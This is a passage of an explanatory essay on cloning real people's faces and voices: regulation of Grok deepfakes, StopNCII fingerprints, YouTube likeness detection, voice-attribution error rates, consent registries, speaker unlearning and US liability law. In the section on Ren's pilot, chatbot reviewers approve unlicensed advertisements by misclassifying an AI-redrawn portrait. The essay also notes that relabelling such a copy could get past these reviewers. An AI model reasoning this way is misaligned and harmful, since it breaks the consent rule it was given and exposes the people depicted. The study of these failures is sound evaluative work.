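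A ban on sexual edits of pictures of real people is a content filter and doesn't depend on consent. For these edits, it is probably a better tool than a consent check, because the service only has to recognise that the picture shows a real person and that the result is sexual. It doesn't have to identify the person, so it avoids the problem with face matching. The ban also stops the few people who want such pictures of themselves, but that doesn't seem like a serious objection.

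The filter has to work, though. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from generating new ones, but the difference is small for the women in them.

#### What regulators have done

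Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. The 14 October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrows the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X, but it set that part aside after X fixed the fault, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom is still gathering evidence and has issued no provisional findings. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

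Ofcom is investigating the network where the pictures spread, but not xAI, the company that built the model. xAI is excluded because of the scope of the Online Safety Act, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026.

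A new EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December. The version negotiators agreed in May covers systems built to make non-consensual sexual images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it has yet to enforce the existing ones. That is a fair question, since neither regulator has made a finding on Grok in almost eleven months, but the ban does apply to the maker of a system, which Ofcom's case can't reach.

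### What other services require

Companies that make reusable talking presenters tend to ask for more evidence of consent than companies that edit single pictures. In 2025, Synthesia and HeyGen, which sell such presenters for business videos, required customers to film the subject giving consent before cloning anyone from video. VisionStory, a similar but cheaper service, tells customers that they need only an image, not a video, and lets them make unlimited characters for free. It also promises that nobody else can see a character, which protects the customer's privacy but makes it harder for the subject to find out about it.

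General image tools mostly rely on their terms of use. In 2025, Google let people upload photos of themselves and others to its Gemini app for editing, while its service for developers filtered out photorealistic images of celebrities. OpenAI's ChatGPT also accepts photos of faces. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) describes how Ren used ChatGPT on 20 November 2026 to turn one photo of Ren into a new photorealistic portrait, with a written prompt to preserve the person's identity. The portrait harmed nobody because Ren was the person in the photo, but anyone else with the photo could have typed the same prompt.

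### Consent after the first yes

Even the cameo, the most careful of these designs, recorded the owner's consent once and then relied on the owner to monitor how others used the cameo. Ren, a researcher at Singapore Management University, argues that the service should instead keep a record of permission and check it at every use. Ren's framework has five controls, each with a test that an outsider could run.

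| Control | What the service must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Check each use against the purpose, channel, duration and form that the subject permitted | The service blocks a request outside those terms |
| Provenance | Trace the file and its changes to a recorded origin | Adding an origin record, with permission unchanged, does not change the decision |
| Attribution | Tell later viewers that AI was involved and who holds the rights | The output carries the required label |
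| Settlement | Record each use and pay what was agreed | Usage record, price and payment match |
| Revocation | Let the subject narrow or withdraw permission | The service blocks requests made after withdrawal |

The revocation test is weaker than it looks because it covers only new requests. Cameos should have passed it, since owners could withdraw access. Ren presents the framework as a hypothesis and tests only scope, provenance and revocation.

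The pilot used Ren's face and a fictional company that wanted it for either a conference programme or a paid skincare advertisement. Five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi) acted as the reviewer on an image platform. Each received the picture, a written licence record and a rule that any use of a real person's likeness needs that person's valid permission for that purpose. The chatbot then had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. The licence was valid, missing, refused, limited to the other purpose, withdrawn, or replaced by the company's claim that the subject had agreed verbally.

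When given the rule, the chatbots followed it perfectly. In the main test, they allowed all 60 requests with a valid licence and none of the 300 without one. Including tests with a Chinese version, a reworded prompt and an edited photo, they wrongly allowed none of 540. When Ren left out the rule and asked for an advertising brief and caption, the chatbots wrote them in 12 of 75 runs without valid permission. ChatGPT accounted for nine of the 12, each time adding a caveat about the licence, which does little to help the subject once the advertisement is written.

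The failures under the rule came when Ren added a record of where the picture came from. The record described the camera photo as an ordinary photograph and the portrait that ChatGPT had made of Ren as AI-generated. The table shows how often the chatbots allowed the skincare advertisement when no licence existed.

| Origin record supplied | Camera photo | AI-generated portrait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 14 |
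| Origin only | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Origin, with the company as copyright holder of the file | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

In all 13 wrong decisions, the chatbot said the rule didn't apply because an AI-generated image shows no real person. Yet every prompt included a note that there was no licence for "the person shown in the attached image", and the portrait was recognisably Ren. In nine of the 13, the chatbot also classed the request as not authorised in the same answer.

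When the record contained an explicit refusal, the chatbots allowed none of 30 requests, whatever the origin of the picture. That is reassuring for people who have filed a refusal, but hardly anybody has. The woman with the running shoes has no record, and the errors occurred in cases like hers. Someone who wanted her face for an advertisement could have an image generator redraw her photo and submit the copy with its accurate "AI-generated" label. Such labels will become more common as disclosure laws spread.

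The pilot is too small to show how often this would work. It used one face and one generated portrait, with three runs for each combination of chatbot, picture and record. Even if the runs were independent, 5 of 15 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The chatbots read a description of the origin record instead of verifying a real one, and they judged requests without generating any pictures. Ren is involved in a commercial project on licensing artists' likenesses, and used Claude to operate the browser during the tests. Claude was the only chatbot that made none of these errors, but the scoring compared each decision with the expected one, so using Claude to operate the browser probably made no difference.

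Ren's remedy is to word the rule to cover any picture of an identifiable person, including AI-generated ones, and to have the reviewer identify the person before considering where the file came from. Rewording the rule takes very little effort and is worth doing, though the pilot didn't test it. Identifying the person will be harder. In two runs with a valid licence, Claude asked for verification of the generated portrait, partly because nothing in the record showed whose face it was. Without a face comparison, only the subject could have confirmed that. Ren scored these requests as errors because the licence was valid, but a human reviewer might reasonably have made the same request.

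## Can a person opt out of being cloned?

The chatbots in Ren's pilot respected a refusal whenever the licence record contained one, so it would help the woman with the running shoes to have a refusal on file. There is no single place to file it, because different organisations run several kinds of opt-out list, and each matches something different.

| Kind of list | What it matches | Who consults it |
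|---|---|---|
| A provider's blocklist | Samples of well-known people the provider has chosen | That provider |
| Fingerprint list, such as StopNCII | Copies of one particular intimate picture or video | Platforms that have joined |
| Search for an enrolled person, such as YouTube's | New uploads that show that person's face or imitate their voice | That platform |
| Registry of permissions | A person's identity and what they allow | AI companies that choose to |
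| Opt-out from training data | A website or page | Data collectors that choose to |

She isn't famous enough to be on a blocklist, and reporters have got past one. Ordinary people can join the other lists, at least in principle.

### Fingerprints of known pictures

StopNCII (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images) is a free service that the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta. A person worried that an intimate picture will spread selects it on their phone or computer, where software computes a digital fingerprint. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with what their users upload and check any match against their own rules. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the service also accepts deepfakes, as long as the subject is an adult, is nude or partly nude in the picture, and has a copy of it.

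For photos, the service uses perceptual fingerprints, which are nearly the same for pictures that look alike. One of them, PDQ, is a string of 256 ones and zeros, and platforms typically treat two pictures as copies if no more than about 31 of these differ. A lightly compressed copy can still match, but cropping or a filter can push it past the limit. For videos, the service uses MD5, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes completely when a single byte of the file changes, so cutting one second off a video prevents a match.

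By November 2025, StopNCII held fingerprints of two million images, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and had handled more than 785,000 cases, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The announcement doesn't include the number of uploads that the fingerprints blocked, which would be a better measure of success. Most victims probably never use the service. SWGfL research cited in an Ofcom press release (2026) suggests that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience this kind of abuse every year. Over StopNCII's first four years, that would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the service's cases worldwide, although this total would count some women more than once.

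Joining used to be voluntary for services everywhere. In May 2026, the British regulator Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use a fingerprint database at least as good as StopNCII's (*Statement*, 2026). The measure took effect on 30 September. Services without such a system must show that something else works equally well, or risk a fine.

Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name. Several services were installing StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked British visitors instead. Blocking avoids enforcement by Ofcom, but people abroad, including any who know the victim, can still see the picture.

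StopNCII also doesn't work on encrypted services, which include most messaging apps, though Ofcom considers instant messaging and adult sites the riskiest places for these images. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* call for matching only "where technically feasible", which leaves a service room to decide that it isn't feasible.

#### Who can use it

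People need a copy of a picture to make a fingerprint of it, and many of those pictured don't have one. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes two women, Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope, whose former partners raped them while they were unconscious and who say that images were taken without their knowledge. Watts described women who now feel they have to search the internet for pictures of themselves. Jess Smith of Ofcom replied that victims only need to report an image once, because every service covered by the recommendation can then use the fingerprint. This is an improvement, but only for victims who have already found the picture.

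Generative AI makes this worse, because each new fake is a new file. A man with one photo of a colleague and an undressing tool can make fifty different pictures in an evening. She would have to find all fifty and submit them in at least three batches, since StopNCII takes at most 20 fingerprints at a time. If he made fifty more the next day, the old fingerprints would not match them. Fingerprints therefore work well against a particular picture that keeps resurfacing, but not against someone who is still making new ones.

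Fingerprints produce few accidental matches, but people could misuse them. Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures, so a politician could submit an embarrassing but fully clothed photo and have platforms look for it. Ofcom calls a fingerprint unverified if, when it entered the database, nobody had established that the picture was intimate image abuse. Its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) suggests that a person may need to look at the first picture that matches such a fingerprint. Checking at that point is sensible, because most submitted pictures may never turn up, and nobody would have to view those.

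### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

YouTube's likeness detection looks for a person instead of a file, so it can find a fake that the subject has never seen. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describes how YouTube developed the tool with the talent agency CAA and opened it in stages. Creators who earn money on the site got access from October 2025, a pilot group of politicians and journalists in March 2026, and talent agencies and their clients in April. Since May, creators aged 18 or over have had access, though not in every country.

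A creator who signs up has to send YouTube a government identity document and a short selfie video. Software computes a template of the face from the selfie and the creator's own videos. The system then scans each newly uploaded video once for that face and adds possible fakes to a list for the creator to review. It doesn't search videos already on the site. For each possible fake, the creator can ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim if the video reuses their own footage, or leave the video up.

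YouTube has extended the tool to voices. In September, it added voice matching to help confirm facial matches (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the company was starting to offer artists who opt in a search for AI imitations of singing voices.

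#### From match to removal

Finding a fake doesn't guarantee its removal. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* promises to protect parody and satire, including of world leaders. Since August 2026, however, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which may block the video entirely. The uploader can dispute the claim on one of four grounds: that the subject consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it or made it with AI, or that the claimed material isn't in it. The last two are the clearest grounds for disputing a false match. Copyright owners often leave a video up and take a share of the revenue, but PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) points out that a likeness claim doesn't offer this option.

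YouTube has said little about the results of its deepfake detection tool. TechYes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, a copy of a report by The Verge, quotes Amjad Hanif, the company's vice-president for creator products. Hanif said that creators might see many matches but that the number of removal requests was "really, really low", because most of the videos turned out to be fairly harmless. He was speaking in March, when nearly all users were professional creators, who may be glad of the attention or used to imitation, so we can infer little about how someone such as a schoolteacher would respond. Some of the matches weren't fakes, since the tool also shows people real footage of themselves that other channels have uploaded.

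The woman with the running shoes can enrol if she runs a YouTube channel, but her father can't because he doesn't have one. The tool would not find a clone of her on TikTok or in a phone call.

#### Handing over a face to protect it

A creator has to hand over more biometric data to be recognised. YouTube stores the selfie video, the template and the creator's legal name for up to three years after the creator last signs in, and keeps details from the identity document in a separate payments profile. The Mercor breach gives reason to worry about a database that links faces to names. Han and colleagues' portraits show that a thief may be able to turn a face template back into a picture.

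For most creators, though, I think the added risk is modest, because YouTube already hosts hours of public video showing their faces. Signing up adds a link to a verified name, and they can have the stored data deleted by turning the feature off. YouTube needs separate consent to use the templates to improve its detection. The tradeoff is different for someone with no public videos, who would be creating a record of their face to guard against a copy that may never exist.

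The search also scans the faces of people who never signed up, including children, because it has to check every face in a video to find the enrolled ones. YouTube says it immediately discards scans of people who haven't enrolled and can't use them to identify those people. It relies on legitimate interests, not consent, to justify the scanning.

### A million people on one list

As with voice blocklists, errors grow with the length of the list. Suppose that a million people have registered their faces and that the system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. With $N$ people registered and a false match rate $f$, the average number of wrong matches for each uploaded face is

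$$Nf = 1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=10$$

The chance that an upload matches nobody wrongly is about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. A lower false match rate helps in proportion:

| False match rate | Wrong matches per upload | Uploads with at least one wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | nearly all |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

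Suppose the platform receives a million videos a day, each showing one face, and compares them with the faces of a million registered people. Of these videos, 1,000 are clones of registered people, and the search finds 900 of them. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, it also produces ten million wrong matches, so only about one match in 11,000 is right. Each registered person would have to review about ten videos of strangers a day. At a rate of 1 in 100 million, there would be 10,000 wrong matches a day, and each person would see one about every hundred days. But the stricter threshold needed for that rate would also miss some of the 900 clones.

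Platforms can reduce wrong matches by adding a second test, such as a detector of AI-made video. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine clips, the ten million wrong matches would fall to 100,000, which is still over a hundred for every clone found. Reviewing the most-viewed videos first also helps, and YouTube lets creators filter their matches by views. The best approach is probably to keep the list short, but then it can't protect everybody.

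### How well can software trace a cloned voice?

Very low false match rates are realistic for faces in good photographs, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 looks optimistic for voices. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. It studies professional Japanese voice actors, who have good reason to want an opt-out list.

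Kato collected about 63 hours of recordings of 1,168 actors, mostly demo clips from agencies' websites, and cut them into pieces of three to four seconds. In the first test, which used only real speech, Kato computed an embedding of each piece and checked whether the most similar other piece came from the same actor. Even after statistical re-ranking, the best general combination of models named the wrong actor for 2.6% of pieces. The figure rose to 13.0% when the matching piece had to come from a different recording, as it would in practice. Voice actors sound alike partly because of their training, but the larger difficulty is that one actor may play a narrator, a child and a villain.

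Kato then cloned 120 of the actors with each of two freely available tools, Seed-VC and Irodori-TTS, and 40 with several versions of a third. Kato compared each clone with a list of about 1,100 actors using two embedding models, a general one trained on VoxCeleb, the collection of YouTube clips, and one trained on Japanese voice actors. The table shows the results for Seed-VC at three thresholds. A clone counts as recognised if it scores above the threshold for the actor it copies, and as a wrongful accusation if the closest match above the threshold is somebody else.

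| Threshold | General model: recognised | General model: wrongful accusation | Voice-actor model: recognised | Voice-actor model: wrongful accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms balanced on real speech | 68% | 19% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 10% false alarms on real speech | 35% | 5.4% | 76% | 0.4% |
| 1% false alarms on real speech | 14% | 0.3% | 57% | 0% |

The general model has no good threshold. One strict enough to avoid almost all wrongful accusations misses six clones in seven. The specialised model is far better at every threshold, but at the strictest one it still misses over 40% of the clones. Some clones fall below the threshold because Kato set it on real recordings, and synthetic speech differs systematically from real speech in the embeddings. These clones can still sound like the actor to a listener.

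#### People who aren't on the list

A list can also produce false matches for people who aren't on it. Kato cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not on the agency list, so every match was an error. With the general model, 54% of the Seed-VC clones and 46% of the Irodori-TTS clones matched an actor on the list. With the specialised model, the figures were 14% and 18%. The freelancers' real recordings caused false matches about as often as their clones did, so the cause is the number of similar voices, not the cloning. Of 60 voices that a model generated from written descriptions, 12% to 17% also matched an actor on the list.

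The table does not show how many innocent people a single clone can implicate. With the specialised model, each Seed-VC clone falsely matched an average of 0.2 innocent actors out of about 1,100 at the balanced threshold, or about 1 in 5,500. At that rate, a list of a million professional voices would produce about 180 false matches per clip. Kato's systems confused voice actors roughly two to six times as often as members of the public. If that ratio carried over to false matches, a list of a million ordinary people would still produce at least 30 per clip.

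The clips were very short, and longer ones should work better. However, the samples Kato used for cloning overlapped with the recordings that represented the actors on the list, which probably made the clones easier to recognise than they would be in practice. Kato notes that no platform or court uses this exact procedure. I think the percentages are specific to this group but the trade-off is general.

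Blocking similar voices can harm people who earn a living from theirs. Suppose a games company pays one actor for the right to clone her voice, and another actor with a similar voice has opted out. A strict opt-out list would block the licensed clone, in effect giving the second actor a veto over the first one's work. Kato recommends testing whether speech is synthetic before comparing voices, setting a threshold for each speaker, and allowing the system to give no answer and pass the case to a person. Even then, Kato thinks the result should prompt an investigation, not automatic enforcement.

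### Registries of permissions

Another approach is to let people state their wishes in one public place. RSL Media, a nonprofit that the actor Cate Blanchett co-founded, opened its Human Consent Registry in Brussels on 23 June 2026. Registration is free. Users verify who they are and mark each use of their identity as green (allowed), yellow (allowed on conditions) or red (prohibited), according to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026). Software translates these choices into a form that AI systems will be able to check. The registry covers a person's name, face, voice and way of moving, and sections for creative works, fictional characters and trademarks are to follow.

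The weak point of the Human Consent Registry is that AI companies don't have to check it. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett launches Human Consent Registry to help protect your likeness* found no means of enforcement and warned that users hand a lot of personal data to a third party. The launch announcement includes praise from CAA and Flawless, which makes AI tools for film, but no commitment by any AI company to consult the registry and no target for sign-ups.

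Even if every provider consulted it, a service would still need something to look up. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) explains that the standard applies to the identity itself "wherever it appears", and not to a particular web address, which is the right aim. If a user types "Cate Blanchett" into an image generator, the service can search for the name. But if the user uploads an unnamed photo of the woman with the running shoes, the service has to recognise her face, which brings back the million-person problem and the need for biometric data. Relying on names alone would also cause problems for the many people who share one.

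The registry may turn out to be more useful after a clone has appeared. It would keep timestamped records of consent, which *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* (Newman, 2026) suggests could serve as evidence for regulators and for people challenging unauthorised uses. A provider could hardly claim it thought someone had agreed if that person had publicly refused a year earlier. The records would therefore be useful even if no AI system ever checked the registry. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would add an official directory, but only for rights in the likenesses of dead people.

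Celebrities who don't want to wait for providers can pay companies such as Loti AI and Vermillio to search the web for fakes and ask sites to remove them. These companies match faces and voices much as YouTube does, but they can search only public pages, and sites can refuse their requests unless a law requires removal. Because the subject has to hire a contractor, monitoring mainly benefits people with agents.

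### Opting out of training data

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors which pages to leave alone. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* describes two newer systems aimed at AI. The internet company Cloudflare manages robots.txt files for its customers, and the RSL 1.0 standard, on which the consent registry builds, lets publishers attach machine-readable licence terms.

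These systems protect websites better than they protect people. The woman with the running shoes doesn't control the robots.txt of the site where she posted her video. A collector can also ignore the file or rely on the law, as Kato did by gathering the actors' recordings under an exception for information analysis in Japanese copyright law. Opting out of training still makes sense for somebody who objects to companies profiting from their recordings without paying them.

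Removing every recording of a person from a model's training data does almost nothing to prevent cloning, because instant cloning copies the voice from a sample the user provides.

### Removing a voice from the model

Speaker unlearning aims to fix this by changing the model so that it produces clear speech in a different voice when a user supplies a sample of someone who has opted out.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) was the first paper to try to make an instant voice-cloning model forget specific people's voices. It used VoiceBox, a speech model from Meta. Its main method trains a copy of the model, with the original as a teacher. When the copy receives a sample of a person to be forgotten, it is trained to produce the speech the teacher would produce with no sample, which comes out in an arbitrary voice. For everyone else, the copy learns to keep imitating the sample. The paper also introduces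 spk-ZRF, a measure of how random the replacement voices are. Randomness matters because always replacing a person's voice with the same substitute would reveal that the person had been forgotten, and would be easier to reverse.

According to *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026), retraining has to be repeated as more people opt out, and it has so far worked only for speakers in the training data. Their alternative, TruS, leaves the model's weights unchanged. As the model generates speech, TruS finds the part of its internal activity that carries the speaker's identity and steers it away from the person who opted out, keeping the rhythm and emotion. Lee and colleagues report that it prevents cloning of opted-out speakers whether or not they were in the training data. This is a big practical advantage because the woman with the running shoes probably wasn't.

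Unlearning should be judged by how much the output still resembles the forgotten person and how much worse the model has become at copying everyone else. Resemblance is usually measured by comparing embeddings, but Kato's results are a reason for caution, since a clone can score below a threshold and still sound like the actor. Listening tests with people who know the speaker would be more convincing. Kato's crowded voices also suggest that the model will get worse mostly at copying people who sound like somebody on the list. An average over all other speakers could hide this problem, which would get worse as the list grew.

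A service that uses steering also has to know when to steer, presumably by recognising that a sample comes from somebody on the list. This requires the same comparison as a blocklist and produces the same errors. Steering makes the errors harder to notice, because a customer whose voice is similar to a listed person's would get a poor copy instead of a refusal, and might never learn why.

Unlearning offers little protection with open-weight models. A developer can release a model that has already unlearned certain people's voices, which is more than a consent gate can achieve, but anyone with the earlier version can keep using it. Users can switch off steering, since it happens while the model runs. They could also fine-tune the model on a minute or two of the person's speech, which may well bring the voice back.

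### Opt-in or opt-out?

Under all of these lists, cloning is allowed unless the subject objects, whereas a consent gate forbids it until the subject agrees.

Opt-in is more accurate than opt-out because a consent gate makes only one comparison, so its error rate doesn't depend on how many people there are in the world. A false match rate of 1 in 5,500 would be excellent for a gate, but at that rate each search of an opt-out list of a million people would return about 180 false matches on average. Opt-in also needs less biometric data, because only people who want a clone have to provide any, and it protects people who have never heard of the service, unlike Sora's opt-out rule for the dead.

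The best argument for opt-out is that requiring permission for every likeness would let people control speech about them. A satirist should not need the prime minister's consent. A permission requirement would also be impossible to meet for a restored portrait of a dead grandfather, because nobody can give consent. These arguments are strongest for images and for famous people. They are quite weak for a private person's voice, because it is hard to think of a satire that needs an exact copy of it, whereas scam calls that impersonate the person do.

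I would therefore make opt-in the default for cloning any living person's voice and for realistic video of private people, with an exception for satire and reporting that a provider could review by hand. Opt-out suits the platforms where clones are posted, because most uploads are lawful, the platform can't ask everyone in them for permission, and a person who objects can point to a particular video. It would be a mistake for a provider to offer an opt-out registry instead of requiring consent before cloning, because it would then rely on the subject to prevent harm that it is better able to prevent itself.

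A man running an open-weight model on his own computer can ignore both gates and lists. But to reach an audience he usually has to post the result on a platform, where fingerprints and face searches apply whichever model he used. This is the best reason to keep building opt-out systems even if every commercial provider adopts a good gate. These systems don't help when he plays a clone to one person over the phone, because the call never passes through a platform that could check it.

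## When does the law hold the maker of a cloning tool responsible?

A man who phones somebody's father in a cloned voice and asks for bail money is committing fraud, and prosecutors can charge him under existing law, but he is hard to find. The company that supplied the cloning tool is easier to find and more likely to have money, so victims and legislators have turned to it. American law can usually hold a company responsible if it made the clone itself or built a tool to copy one particular person. It is much harder to hold a company responsible if its tool lets any customer copy anybody, and the leading bill in Congress would mostly keep it that way. The EU has a stricter rule for sexual images, and several other countries put lighter duties on providers.

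### The right of publicity

Most American states give people some control over the commercial use of their identity, known as the right of publicity. California's statute applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent, and New York's covers uses for advertising or trade. Courts have added further protection. In 1988, a federal appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. That ruling covered only professional singers with widely known voices, so it would not help the woman with the running shoes.

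Claims over the use of a person's identity depend on who used it and whether they did so for gain. Somebody who puts a clone of a person in an investment advertisement has clearly used that person's identity for gain. The toolmaker can reply that it sold software, the customer chose the voice, and it had never heard of the person cloned. In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a similar argument in the country rapper Mikel Knight's lawsuit against Facebook over pages that users had set up to attack him. Facebook had sold advertising that appeared beside those pages, but the court held that it had not itself used his identity.

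*Lehrman v. Lovo* is the best example of publicity law applying to a provider. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelancing site Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400. They allege that the clients worked for Lovo, one of the cloning services in the Consumer Reports test, and had promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. Lovo allegedly sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

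In July 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed their contract claims against Lovo to go ahead, along with their claims under New York's likeness and consumer-protection statutes. The judge dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, partly because copyright protects a recording but not the sound of a voice. At this early stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true. Still, the judge held that New York's old likeness statute can cover a synthetic copy of a voice, which Lovo had disputed.

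Lovo was exposed to liability because, according to the plaintiffs, it picked the voices, made the clones and sold them. If a customer had uploaded a recording of Lehrman and ticked Lovo's box, the customer would have been the obvious defendant, and Lovo could have made an argument similar to Facebook's.

Google and Meta have asked federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Even if the narrators win, a rule about which recordings a company may train on wouldn't settle whose voice a customer may copy afterwards.

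### The NO FAKES bill

Congress has been working on a national rule since a discussion draft in 2023. The current text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), is the fourth version, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. It would give everyone, famous or not, a federal property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. Labelling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

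Under the bill, anyone who made an unauthorised replica available to the public could face a civil suit. A fake advertisement on Facebook is public, but a phone call to one person probably isn't, so the bill would do little about the family-emergency scam. It also wouldn't cover a sexual fake that its maker never shares.

#### Three tests for a tool

A separate provision covers tools. It would make a person or company liable for offering the public a product or service that meets any one of these tests:

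- **Design.** The tool's primary design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people.
- **Use.** The tool has little commercially significant use apart from producing such replicas.
- **Marketing.** The seller promotes the tool for producing them, or knows that a partner is doing so.

Congress used almost the same tests in 1998 to ban tools for breaking copy protection. That law applies to any device built to defeat the protection on films or software, whatever the buyer wants to copy. The words "specifically identified" make the NO FAKES version much narrower, because a tool that can copy anyone isn't designed to copy a particular person.

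A general voice service such as ElevenLabs easily passes the use test because its customers narrate audiobooks and dub videos. It also passes the marketing test because it advertises the ability to clone a voice, not the ability to clone a particular stranger. The result under each test is the same whether the service asks for a live consent recording, asks customers to tick a box, or asks for nothing.

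A service's liability for the ready-made voices it offers is a separate question from its liability for a general cloning tool. Speechify offers an imitation of Barack Obama's voice called "Mr. President". If Obama didn't agree to it, the voice looks like a product marketed to produce a replica of a specifically identified person. A court could hold Speechify liable for that voice without holding it liable for its general cloning tool.

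A hobbyist might train a small add-on file on thirty pictures of one actress and post it on a hosting site. The file is made to produce pictures of her and has hardly any other use, so it fails the design and use tests. If the page carries her name, the file also fails the marketing test. The hobbyist would be liable, but the company that made the underlying general image generator would not. After Civitai's purge, users re-uploaded such files under names like "Test model", and a defendant might argue that an unnamed file identifies nobody. That argument shouldn't succeed under the design test, which depends on whom the maker built the file to copy, but the missing name would make the case harder to prove.

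The most troubling case is an app that undresses whoever appears in an uploaded photo, since its makers have no specific woman in mind. A victim's lawyer could argue that the user identifies a person by uploading her picture, but the bill reads more naturally as requiring the tool itself to target a particular person. On that reading, the app's maker would face less legal risk under the bill than a teenager who trained a model of one singer.

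#### Knowledge and the safe harbour

Failing one of the tests isn't enough for liability. A toolmaker that isn't an online service would also have to know, or wilfully avoid knowing, that its product was of the forbidden kind. Even then, it could avoid liability by removing the product as soon as feasible after learning of the problem. These protections make sense for a shop that stocks an app without inspecting it, but they would help the person who trained the model of the actress much less, because that person knew from the start.

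The bill also has a safe harbour for general tools. A supplier could not be held liable, directly or secondarily, for replicas that other people publish merely because it supplied the tool, unless the tool itself fails one of the three tests. Courts usually use secondary liability to hold a business responsible for knowingly helping somebody else break the law. Without the safe harbour, a victim could argue that a voice service had carried on regardless after hundreds of complaints about cloned strangers, but under the bill those complaints wouldn't matter.

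There is a reasonable argument for the safe harbour. A camera maker isn't liable for blackmail photographs, and a company that faced a lawsuit for every misuse might stop offering voices to people who have lost their own. But the safe harbour has no conditions. Congress could have limited it to providers that verify consent, which would have given Speechify and Lovo a strong reason to improve their consent checks. The bill already makes hosting sites' protection depend on their conduct.

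#### Takedowns and fingerprints

Platforms that mainly carry material uploaded by the public would have to register an agent with the US Copyright Office to receive complaints. After a valid notice, the platform would have to remove the replica or tool as soon as technically and practically feasible, and tell both the person who complained and the uploader. For replicas, it would also have to remove later uploads that match the digital fingerprint of the reported file. It would have no general duty to search for fakes.

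The fingerprint duty covers copies of a work that contains a replica, such as a fake video, but it doesn't mention tools. If the actress got the model of her removed from Hugging Face and somebody uploaded the same file the next morning, she would apparently have to complain again, which seems to be an oversight.

The bill also defines a fingerprint as a code that is "effectively certain" not to confuse two pieces of material. Cryptographic fingerprints meet that standard, but the perceptual ones that StopNCII uses for photos may not, because they also match similar pictures. Platforms could still use perceptual fingerprints voluntarily.

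A site whose primary function is distributing forbidden tools would not count as an online service, so it would lose these protections. This rule would apply to a website devoted to models of celebrities, but it probably wouldn't have applied to Civitai, where models of real people made up 15% of the add-on files.

#### What a violation would cost

Successful plaintiffs would receive their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that is larger.

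| Defendant | Unauthorised replica | Forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per tool |
| Company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| Online service that didn't try | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per tool |

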